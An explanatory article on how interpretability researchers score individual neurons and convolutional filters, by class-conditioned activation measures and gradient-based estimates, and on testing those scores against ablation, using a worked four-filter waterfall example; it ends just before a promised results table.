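# Validating neuron and filter attribution scores: testing whether a trained network relies on the units they flag

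## What a unit's score says, and what it means for a network to rely on a unit

Researchers compute neuron attribution scores for individual parts of a trained neural network to identify which parts matter to its output. Some scores measure how strongly a part responds to one kind of input, such as photographs of waterfalls. Others estimate how much the part adds to a particular output. A high score is a reason to suspect that the network relies on the part, but confirming this requires disabling the part and seeing what changes.

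People often act on a unit's score without testing whether the network relies on that unit. Engineers prune networks by deleting whatever ranks lowest, and *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) observes that people take for granted the rule behind a common form of pruning, which is to keep the largest weights. People who edit a language model's behaviour tend to choose which features to alter by looking at the text that activates them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) worked with features that a second network had extracted from a model's activations, and their edits improved two- to threefold once they discarded the features with little effect on the output. Most explanations of single neurons also describe only which inputs produce a high activation, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in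 *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

### Layers, filters and logits

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers. Each neuron multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Training sets the weights and biases. Many networks use a function called the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

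Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers. In these layers, a small window of weights, called a filter, slides across the image or the previous layer's output and produces one value at each position. These values form a grid called the filter's feature map. For example, a filter that matches falling white water produces high values wherever the image contains it. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used "unit" for both a single neuron in an ordinary layer and a whole feature map in a convolutional one. To measure how selective a feature map was, they first averaged its values into a single activation per image.

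The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number, called its logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus that of a specified rival class, so it is positive when the correct class has the higher logit. The gradient of an output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a value that does not depend on the current input, such as zero, while leaving the rest of the network as it was.

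### Responding, contributing and being needed

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, considered a unit that activates on trees and asked whether it had a causal role or the correlation was spurious. A label such as "waterfall unit" is ambiguous. It can mean that the unit responds to waterfalls, that it contributes to the output on a particular picture, or that the network needs it to answer "waterfall".

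Response is the easiest of these to establish. Researchers run many images through the network and compare the unit's activations, often with a selectivity index, which compares the unit's mean activation on its preferred class with its mean on the others. This calculation leaves out the layers after the unit, so it cannot show what those layers do with the unit's signal.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how far a unit's responses can mislead about its function by studying a system whose design is fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502 processor as it started up three video games and analysed its transistors the way neuroscientists analyse brain cells. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. The paper presents five of these, and none is directly connected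 to that brightness. Their apparent tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Neural networks have the same problem, in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers (networks that split an image into patches and process a list of activations, called a "token", for each patch) on a counting task. In the final layer, a simple classifier could accurately read the count from the objects' tokens, but replacing those tokens with ones from another image no longer affected the network's prediction. In the middle layers, the same swap flipped predictions, although the classifier could recover little about the count. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish represented information from used information on these grounds. They cite a parallel from human vision,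 where researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience to describe a unit's contribution. The unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, its projective field is its effect on the output, and its contribution combines the two. In the simplest case, where a unit feeds a logit directly, the contribution is the activation times the weight. A ReLU unit's activation can never be negative, but its contribution can be, so a score built from activations alone will not show when a strongly active unit pushes the output down.

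In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) show how much difference this makes. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a given score ranked highest, ablated them one at a time, and recorded the fall in the logit of the predicted class. Activation alone had a correlation of 0.07 with those falls, while activation multiplied by gradient had a correlation of 0.92. As they warn, the second figure somewhat overstates how good the method is, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient.

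Melander and colleagues call contribution a direct causal measure, which is a little strong for an estimate made from gradients without removing anything from the network. A gradient describes small changes around the network's actual state. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that in a highly nonlinear network such local information can misrepresent a component's overall importance, even after averaging over many inputs. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which deals with a network that predicts the activity of DNA sequences, notes that a unit can also appear highly relevant to a prediction by chance alone.

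A network may not need a unit that contributes to its output, because other units may carry the same signal. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes such a case in a language model with legible logical units. One unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words, but ablating its readout changed the next-word predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a negligible amount. The model still relied on the distinction itself. Removing the direction that carried it in the layer's output, across all units at once, hurt the model 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size.

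In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl the general rule that evidence of a correlation between two things does not justify a claim about what happens when someone changes one of them. A selectivity score is evidence of correlation, whatever its size.

### Reliance as a counterfactual

A network's reliance on a unit is the degree to which a stated behaviour of the network would change if the unit no longer carried its signal. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened, and it has no definite value until one names the behaviour, the inputs and the value that replaces the unit's activation. For a unit *u*:

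reliance on *u* = average over *x* in *D* of [ *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*, with *a* set to *r*) ]

Here *D* is the set of inputs, *m* is the number that measures the behaviour, *a* is the activation of *u*, and *r* is the replacement. A positive result means that ablation lowers *m*. Li and Janson define a component's importance similarly, using a chosen subtask, a measure of performance on it, and a replacement that carries no information about the input.

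Whether a network appears to rely on a unit can depend on which behaviour is measured. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfall images by 50 points. With equal numbers of test images per class, a 50-point loss on one of 365 classes changes overall accuracy by only about 0.14 points. The network can therefore rely heavily on this unit to classify waterfalls while hardly relying on it to classify scenes in general.

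Accuracy and margin can give different results as well. If ablating a unit shrinks a margin from 10 to 2, the network loses most of its lead over the rival but still answers correctly. Its reliance on the unit is then large when measured by margin and zero when measured by accuracy.

The inputs matter because setting a waterfall filter to zero changes nothing on a photograph of a kitchen where the filter was already at zero. The replacement value matters too. Morcos and colleagues found that holding feature maps at their average did more damage than holding them at zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a model.

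Joshi and colleagues would call the average in the formula an interventional quantity, because they reserve "counterfactual" for a single input under a change that nobody has observed. The distinction matters little for one unit and one replacement value, because the classifier's weights are fixed and an experimenter can run the same image with and without the unit. It matters more when someone extends the result to images outside *D*.

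The definition also concerns the network as trained, without any retraining after units are removed. Bau and colleagues forced units to output zero and did not retrain the network, whereas studies of network compression have removed many units and recovered the overall accuracy by retraining. Those studies measure what a network can learn to do without. Hu and colleagues describe a similar difference in zebra finches. Briefly silencing a song region disrupts a bird's singing at once, while a permanent lesion causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so the immediate damage overstates what the region itself does. Li and Janson separate the loss of an ablated unit's information from the disruption that an ill-fitting replacement value causes in later layers. A raw drop in performance includes both effects, so it may also overstate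 what the unit does.

Even a clean measurement of how much a network relies on a unit does not show what the unit does. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of their simulated chip one by one. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, in 1,560 cases none of the three games would start, and some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. For a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs, the experiment established only that the game does not start without it. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and have no special connection with any game.

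### Four filters and a waterfall

A made-up example shows how response, contribution and reliance differ. Suppose the last convolutional layer of a classifier has four filters, A to D, and the average of each feature map feeds the logits directly. The margin of "waterfall" over its closest rival is then a weighted sum of the four averages plus a bias of −4.5. Each filter's weight in this sum is its weight for the waterfall logit minus its weight for the rival's, so it measures how much the margin changes when the filter's average activation rises by 1.

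| Filter | Mean activation on waterfall images | Mean activation on other images | Weight in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1 |

With all four filters in place, the average margin on waterfall images is (0 × 6.0) + (1 × 3.0) + (1 × 2.0) + (1 × 2.0) − 4.5 = 2.5, so "waterfall" wins. The average margin can be computed from the average activations because the margin is linear in the activations.

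Filter A has by far the strongest response to waterfalls. B responds nearly as strongly to everything else as it does to waterfalls, and C and D have identical figures. Which of the four filters does the network rely on for the margin on the waterfall images, if the replacement value is zero?

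## Scoring a unit by its activation on each class

The network relies most on B. Setting B to zero lowers the average margin by 3.0, from 2.5 to −0.5, so the rival class now leads. Setting C or D to zero lowers the margin by 2.0. Scoring by activation alone would pick A, but setting A to zero changes nothing because its weight in the margin is 0.

A class-conditioned activation score compares a unit's activation on inputs of one class with its activation on other inputs. It requires labelled inputs and the activations they produce, but no gradients or interventions, so it takes little compute even for a network with thousands of units. But there are many ways to calculate such a score, and a unit that stands out on one measure can look ordinary on another.

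### From images to class averages

The first step is to choose the images, and the comparison images matter as much as those of the class. To find face-selective units, *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* compared 50 frontal photographs of faces with 50 images of other objects. For a classifier, the comparison set is usually every other class. A unit that responds to round shapes might look face-selective when the comparison images show chairs, but much less so when they show clocks and plates. Oikarinen and colleagues add that anyone who labels a unit using one set of images should evaluate the label on a separate set, to avoid overfitting.

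The next step is to run the images through the network and record the unit's activation on each. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) record it after the nonlinearity (a ReLU in many networks), which gives the value that later layers receive.

A filter produces a grid of values for each image, so most scores have to pool the grid into one number. Three common choices are the mean, the maximum and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values). If a feature map with 100 positions has the value 10 at one position and zero at the rest, the mean is 0.1, the maximum is 10 and the L2 norm is 10. If all 100 positions have the value 1, the mean is 1, the maximum is 1 and the L2 norm is 10. The second map therefore scores ten times as high as the first under the mean, a tenth as high under the maximum, and the same under the L2 norm.

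Averaging is still common. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it, for example. It suits the four-filter example, where the averages feed the logits directly, but it works less well for a filter that detects small objects, because a strong response in one corner of the image nearly vanishes in the average. Some researchers skip pooling and score every position of the map separately.

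The last step before the comparison is to average the pooled activations over the images of each class. In the formulas below, μ₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class in question and μ₀ is its mean on the other images. The corresponding standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₀, and the numbers of images are n₁ and n₀.

### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their index from measures that neuroscientists use for brain cells:

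selectivity index = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀)

They computed it for the class with the highest mean activation. The result is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for all classes and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a dead unit, which never activates, scores 0 instead of causing a division by zero. Other papers call the same quantity class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) or, for faces, the face selectivity index (FSI).

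For the waterfall example, the index gives:

- A: (6.0 − 0.5) / (6.0 + 0.5) = 0.85
- B: (3.0 − 2.5) / (3.0 + 2.5) = 0.09
- C and D: (2.0 − 0.2) / (2.0 + 0.2) = 0.82

This order is the exact reverse of the order by reliance. The example shows that such a reversal can happen, but ablation experiments are needed to find out how often it happens in trained networks.

The index depends only on the ratio of the two means. A unit that responds twice as strongly to its class as to other images scores 1/3, one that responds 12 times as strongly scores 0.85, and one that responds 19 times as strongly scores 0.9. Because multiplying a unit's activations by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, researchers can compare units whose activations have very different scales. Adding a constant to the activations does change the ratio. Adding 5 to filter C's output, for example, would raise its means to 7.0 and 5.2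 and lower its index from 0.82 to 0.15, although the filter would separate waterfalls from other images as well as before.

Negative activations also cause problems. Some networks use the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that can output slightly negative values. If the two means are 1.0 and −0.5, the index is 3, which has no sensible interpretation. *Feature contamination* (2024) therefore uses absolute values in the denominator, which gives an index of 1 in this case. The face study with 50 photographs measures responses relative to a blank image, and sets the index to 1 whenever the face response is positive and the object response is negative. *Feature contamination* also compares the top class with the mean over all classes, including the top class. With ten classes, a unit that responds to only one scores 0.82 instead of 1, so indices from different papers are not always on the same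 scale.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a related score based on all the class means. It divides each mean by their sum, treats the results as a probability distribution *p*, and computes 1 − H(*p*)/log(10) for ten classes, where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the distribution is spread. A unit that responds equally to two classes and to no others scores 0.70. The score measures how concentrated the unit's activity is but does not identify which class it is concentrated on.

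All these scores start from averages, which can hide how a unit responds to individual images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, constructed an example with ten classes of 100 images each, in which a unit activates on one image and is at zero for the other 999. Its mean on every other class is zero, so its selectivity index is 1, the highest possible value, even though it misses 99 of the 100 images in its class (a recall of 1%). A detector that activates strongly on all 100 images and on nothing else has the same index. They also constructed a unit that is highly active for every class but slightly more so for one. The images that activate it most all belong to that class, but its index is only 0.06.

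### Taking the spread into account

The standardised mean difference, which some papers call d-prime (d′) and others Cohen's d, divides the difference between the means by the typical spread of the activations:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √[(σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2]

*Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021) uses d′ to compare a neuron's activations on faces with those on images without faces. Adding a constant to the activations or rescaling them does not change d′. It can also rank filters differently from the selectivity index. Suppose that filter A's activations vary widely, with a standard deviation of 6 on waterfalls and 1 elsewhere, while filter C's vary little, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. Then A's d′ is 1.3 and C's is 4.4, although A has the higher selectivity index.

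A t statistic replaces the spread of the activations with the uncertainty of the means:

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀)

If both groups contain n images, t equals d′ times √(n/2). A negligible d′ of 0.1 gives a t of 0.5 with 50 images per group and about 7 with 10,000. A large t is therefore evidence of a difference, but the difference may be tiny. When all units are scored on the same two equal-sized groups of images, t and d′ rank them identically.

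The Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses only the order of the activations. One way to compute its statistic is to pair every image in the class with every image outside it and count the pairs in which the class image has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is expected to be 0.5 for a unit unrelated to the class. A few extreme activations can shift a mean a long way but barely affect the ranks, which makes the test useful for units that are inactive on most images.

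### Treating the unit as a detector

Another approach is to count the unit as "on" when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, then check how well "on" matches the class. Four counts are enough to measure this: true positives (TP, class images above the threshold), false negatives (FN, class images below it), false positives (FP, other images above it) and true negatives (TN, other images below it).

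precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

informedness = recall + TN / (TN + FP) − 1

Informedness is the recall minus the share of other images on which the unit's activation exceeds the threshold. It is 0 for a unit that is on equally often for both groups and 1 for a perfect detector. Researchers can try every threshold and report the maximum.

Precision is often computed over a fixed number of the images that activate a unit most, which avoids choosing a threshold. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced this version in 2015, showing human raters the 60 images that activated a unit most. If 50 of the 60 show lamps, the unit's precision for lamps is 0.83. They called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. The maximum possible precision depends on the number of test images in the class. If a class has 50, precision among the top 100 images cannot exceed 0.5.

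These measures give very different scores to the artificial unit that activates on a single image. With a threshold just above zero, its precision is perfect because the only image above the threshold belongs to the class. But its informedness is 0.01 and its d′ is 0.14, both close to the zero that a useless unit would score.

### Correlation, information and overlap

Zhou and colleagues also correlated each unit's activation *x* with the probability *p* that the network assigns to a class:

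correlation = average of [(x − mean of x)(p − mean of p)] / (σₓ σₚ)

This replaces the true label with the network's own output, which comes closer to measuring what the unit does for the network, but it is still only a correlation. Filter A would probably correlate strongly with the waterfall probability, because A is active on the same images where C and D raise the waterfall logit.

Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. After sorting activations into bins *a*, one sums over all bins and classes *c*:

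I = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

Morcos and colleagues used mutual information alongside the selectivity index because it would pick up a unit with a little information about every class, which has a low index. Mutual information does not show whether a unit turns on or off for a class, so a unit that is silent on waterfalls and active on everything else can score as high as a waterfall detector. The artificial unit with a single active image provides 0.003 bits of information about whether an image belongs to the active image's class, out of a possible 0.47.

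*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses mutual information to compute a relative score of how selective a neuron is for a concept. For each concept, it finds the fraction of neurons that have at least as much information about the concept as the given neuron, and converts this fraction into a surprisal, which is high when the fraction is small. The neuron's selectivity for a concept is that concept's share of the neuron's total surprisal over all concepts. According to the paper, a shorter list of concepts tends to produce higher scores.

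The measures so far use one label per image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used labels for individual pixels, so they could check whether a filter responds in the right place. For each filter, they found the activation level that only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset exceed. They then enlarged each feature map to the size of the image, marked the regions above that level, and compared them with the region that people had labelled as, say, "lamp". The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

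IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

Both counts run over the whole dataset, not image by image. Bau and colleagues called a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. The cut-off may be low partly because the procedure limits how high the IoU can go. If a filter marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even when every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues also found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of the networks they compared stable.

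They also checked the labels with human raters. Among the filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written. The method also depends on its list of concepts, so a filter that matches something nobody labelled gets a low score. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that IoU doesn't show whether the network needs the unit, and the same is true of every other measure in this section.

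### How far the measures disagree in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues tested several of these measures on the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations in its last three hidden layers. They analysed a random sample of units from each layer, made up of 233 of the 256 filters in the convolutional layer conv5, 2,738 of the 4,096 neurons in the fully connected layer fc6, and 2,239 of the 4,096 neurons in the fully connected layer fc7. Because they left out misclassified images, their results describe how the units respond only to images that the network classifies correctly.

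By the selectivity index, AlexNet appears to have many specialized neurons. In fc7, 1,487 of the sampled neurons scored above 0.9, but only 14 of them had a precision above 0.9. The table shows the unit with the highest index and the unit with the highest precision in each layer. In the table, precision is measured over the 100 images that activate a unit most.

| Unit | Selectivity index | Precision |
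|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| conv5.78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

In each of the three layers, the unit with the highest index has very low precision. Across all units, the index has a correlation of 0.38 with precision and only 0.14 with maximum informedness.

The index was also poor at singling out one class. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best. Neuron fc7.0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was the orangutan. Several classes can score high because many neurons are inactive on most images. Their average over a thousand classes is therefore very low, and any class that activates them occasionally will be far above it.

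High precision can also mislead. Neuron fc6.1199 looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show one. But the dataset contains 1,241 correctly classified images of Monarchs, so those 59 are only about 5% of the class. Another 72 do not activate the neuron at all. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activate a unit more strongly than every image from other classes. The highest share for any unit was 8%.

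At the threshold that maximises informedness, fc6.1199 scores 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above this threshold were not butterflies. They call this share a false-alarm rate, although they define that term as the share of non-butterfly images that exceed the threshold, which is at most 18% when informedness is 0.82. Because butterflies are rare, a unit could be fairly good at separating them from other images and still exceed its threshold mostly on other images. Eighteen per cent of the roughly 720,000 other images would be about 130,000, compared with at most 1,241 butterflies.

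Gale and colleagues conclude that precision and the selectivity index give misleadingly high estimates, and that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, but the second depends on how strictly one defines a detector, as they acknowledge. The second conclusion also does not settle whether the network needs these units, since later layers combine thousands of activations and can use a unit that would be a bad detector on its own.

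They found similar disagreements with IoU. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the filter with the highest IoU for "bus" had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most. Their test used whole-image labels and only 300 bus images out of 100,000, whereas the IoU came from labelled regions in a different dataset, so the two numbers measure somewhat different things.

### Four ways to find face-selective units

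Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, made a similar comparison for faces and also compared the results with ablation. Their main network, a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects, was a good test case because it was already known to contain filters whose removal specifically harms face recognition. They compared the selectivity index, d′, a rank-sum test and a series of t-tests against each non-face category, each with its own cut-off.

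When they scored every position of a feature map separately, the index flagged up to 20% of positions as face-selective, and the other three methods flagged at most 3%. When they pooled each map and scored whole filters, d′ flagged the most, up to 35%. Mean pooling consistently gave fewer face-selective filters than pooling by the maximum or the L2 norm. These shares depend on the cut-offs as well as the measures. An index above 0.3 requires a response not quite twice as strong to faces as to other categories, while the t-tests required a significant preference for faces over every other category. A stricter cut-off for the index would have narrowed the gap between it and the other methods.

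The rankings do not depend on cut-offs. Lado and Dobs ranked the filters of the last convolutional layer by the damage from removing them and compared this ranking with each measure. The selectivity index came closest, with a Spearman correlation of −0.29. The minus sign appears to arise because they correlated a ranking from one measure with the raw values of another. If rank 1 goes to the most selective filter, a high value goes with a low rank number, so agreement produces a negative correlation. They do not explain the sign, but they treat −0.29 as the best agreement, which fits this reading. Even so, a correlation of this size is weak and corresponds to about 8% of the variation in the ranks.

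The d′, rank-sum and t-test rankings were similar to one another and differed from both the index and the ablation ranking. This is expected from the formulas, because all three account for the spread or overlap of the activations and the index does not.

Lado and Dobs then took 96 filters chosen by each measure and trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from the filters' activations. The accuracy was very similar for all the measures. They take this to mean that each measure captures comparable task-relevant information. It could also mean that many different sets of 96 filters in this layer would give similar accuracy. The study covers one category and one architecture, and Lado and Dobs call for tests on others.

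### Choosing a measure

Oikarinen and colleagues compare measures without ablation. They take a label that fits a neuron well and change it in two ways. In one test they remove half of the positive labels at random, as if "cat" had become "black cat". In the other they double the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if "cat" had become "animal". A good measure should give the changed label a lower score. Only five of the 18 measures, including correlation and IoU, did so for more than 90% of neurons in every version of both tests.

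The plain difference μ₁ − μ₀, the rank-sum statistic and informedness all failed the test with missing labels. (Oikarinen and colleagues list the last two, in rescaled form, as inverse AUC and inverse balanced accuracy.) If a class makes up one image in a thousand, moving half of its images to the comparison group leaves the class mean unchanged and hardly changes the mean of the rest. These measures therefore have trouble telling a unit for cats from a unit for black cats. Precision failed the test with added labels, because adding labels never removes a correct label from the most active images.

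The selectivity index was not among the 18, but its behaviour on an ideal unit can be calculated. If the unit is active on all the cats and nothing else, adding random images to the class halves μ₁ and leaves μ₀ at zero, so the index stays at 1. Removing half of the cats from a rare class lowers it by about 0.001 or less. The index is convenient because it needs only two means. Leavitt and Morcos chose it partly because it is differentiable, which let them train networks to be more or less selective. In the one comparison with ablation above, it also did better than its rivals, though the absolute difference was small.

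Other measures are better for most other purposes. d′ measures how cleanly a unit separates two groups, and the rank-sum statistic does the same for units with a few extreme activations. A t-test is appropriate for checking whether the groups differ at all. When people have to label the images, precision among the top images takes little work because they need to look at only those, but it should be reported with recall. Mutual information suits units that carry information about several classes. IoU is the only one of these measures that checks where a unit responds, but it requires pixel-level labels.

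Correlation has the best record as a single measure of how well a label fits a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and recorded how consistently each measure scored correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the difference in means 0.70. Those neurons were easy to label because the function of an output neuron is fixed in advance.

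## Scoring a unit by its estimated effect on the output

Unlike an activation score, a gradient reflects what the layers after a unit do with its signal. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates the effect of ablating the unit without performing the ablation. The main advantage is speed. For each input, ablating every unit separately takes one run of the network per unit, and Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models typically contain millions of neurons. A gradient score needs only one forward pass and one backward pass to cover all units.

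### From a gradient to an estimated ablation

Hold the input fixed and treat the behaviour *m* as a function of one unit's activation *a*. A first-order Taylor approximation replaces this function with its tangent line at the current activation. If *r* is the replacement value, then:

m(r) ≈ m(a) + (r − a) × ∂m/∂a

Rearranging gives the estimated loss from the ablation:

m(a) − m(r) ≈ (a − r) × ∂m/∂a

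For zero ablation, *r* is 0 and the estimate becomes a × ∂m/∂a, or gradient times activation. Other replacements, such as a mean, need the longer formula. When the replacement comes from another specific input, researchers call the estimate attribution patching. For a filter, they compute the product at each position of the feature map and add up the results.

In the waterfall example, the gradient of the margin with respect to a filter's average activation is simply the filter's weight. The scores for zero ablation are therefore:

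- A: 6.0 × 0 = 0
- B: 3.0 × 1 = 3
- C and D: 2.0 × 1 = 2

These match the true effects exactly because the margin is linear in the activations, and a linear function is its own tangent line. The estimate is just as exact for other replacement values, but the ranking can change. If each filter's activation is replaced with its mean on other images, B scores only (3.0 − 2.5) × 1 = 0.5, while C and D score 1.8. Most of B's score under zero ablation comes from activation that it has on every image.

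### From single inputs to a class score

Each estimate applies to one input, so to score a unit for a class, researchers usually average the product of its activation and gradient over images of that class. They have to multiply before averaging because the gradient changes from image to image. Suppose a unit has activation 4 and gradient 0 on half the images, and activation 0 and gradient 1 on the rest. Every product is 0, but the average activation times the average gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

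Positive and negative scores can cancel in the average. A unit that raises the margin by 3 on half the waterfall images and lowers it by 3 on the other half has a class score of 0. This score is correct for the average margin, but ablating the unit could still change many individual predictions. Reporting the average absolute score as well would reveal such a unit.

Cancellation also happens inside a single feature map. Melander and colleagues separated the positive and negative contributions of each filter in ResNet-50, an image classifier, before summing over positions. In early layers, filters with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, so a filter's net score there can understate its effect. This relationship weakened in later layers. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that almost every filter in a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews pushed consistently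 towards one sentiment across about 4,000 examples, so averaging over inputs should cause little cancellation in that network.

Yamamoto and colleagues score a neuron at each token (a word or piece of a word) and keep only the highest score instead of taking a plain average. They give more weight to questions that the model answers correctly with high confidence. Taking the maximum prevents positive and negative effects from canceling, but it discards the negative ones. A neuron that helps at one token and does equal harm at another gets a high score, although its estimated net effect is zero. Yamamoto and colleagues also subtract each neuron's score on a control set that contains the answer choices without the questions, which removes neurons that help only with the multiple-choice format.

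### Saturation, overshoot and paths

In a real network the output is not linear in a unit's activation, so the tangent line can be badly wrong. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny networks. Each published example contains a small error, corrected below.

The first case is saturation, where small changes in the unit's activation no longer change the output. An input *x* = 1 produces an activation *y* = 2*x* = 2, and the output is min(*y*, 1) = 1. (The paper has "max", but then the output would not be saturated.) Setting *y* to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at *y* = 2 is 0, so gradient times activation is also 0.

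The second is a case of overshoot. The activation is *y* = *x* and the output is max(*y* − 1, 0). With *x* = 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, which is 11 times the true effect. (The paper uses an input slightly below 1, where the gradient is actually 0 and the score is correct.)

Path methods address both problems by collecting gradients along a route from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, to the actual input *x*. At step α, which runs from 0 to 1, the input is *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′). Dhamdhere and colleagues compare two such scores:

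internal influence = ∫ ∂m/∂a dα

conductance = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫ (∂m/∂a)(∂a/∂xᵢ) dα

The sum runs over the parts of the input, such as pixels. Internal influence is the unit's average gradient along the path. Conductance also takes account of how much the activation changes, as is easier to see in an equivalent formula that Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, derived with the chain rule:

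conductance = ∫ (∂m/∂a)(da/dα) dα

A unit's conductance is the sum, over many small steps, of the gradient times the change in activation. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on the baseline, a property known as completeness. In the waterfall example, with a baseline on which all four filters are at zero, the conductances are 0, 3, 2 and 2. They add up to 7, which is the margin of 2.5 minus the bias of −4.5. The internal influences are the weights 0, 1, 1 and 1.

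The table compares the scores in both examples and in a third from the same paper, in which the activation is *y* = −*x*, the output is *y*, and *x* = 1.

| Example | True effect of setting *y* to zero | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overshoot | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Negative activation | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

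Completeness guarantees that conductance is right every time here, because each network has only one unit in the layer and that unit's activation on the baseline is zero. The guarantee doesn't hold with two units. Suppose the output is min(*y*₁ + *y*₂, 1) and both activations are 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1. Gradient times activation correctly gives each unit 0, while conductance gives each 0.5. Conductance divides credit for the output among the units, and a unit's share doesn't always equal the effect of ablating it alone.

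Conductance also depends on the baseline. If a filter in a linear network is equally active on the black image and on the photograph, its conductance is 0 however large its weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes more generally that path methods reduce the saturation problem, but their results still depend on the baseline and the path.

Another remedy is to calculate the saturating step exactly. Language models use a function called the softmax to set how much attention each earlier token gets, and it saturates when one token gets nearly all the attention. *AtP* (2024) recomputes the softmax with the replacement value in place and uses gradients only for the rest of the network.

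### Checking the estimates against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested four scores in a GoogLeNet with 5,484 filters, using the 100 ImageNet images and single-filter ablations described earlier. They repeated the test on 100 inputs to the sentiment network. The table gives each score's correlation with the measured effects of ablation.

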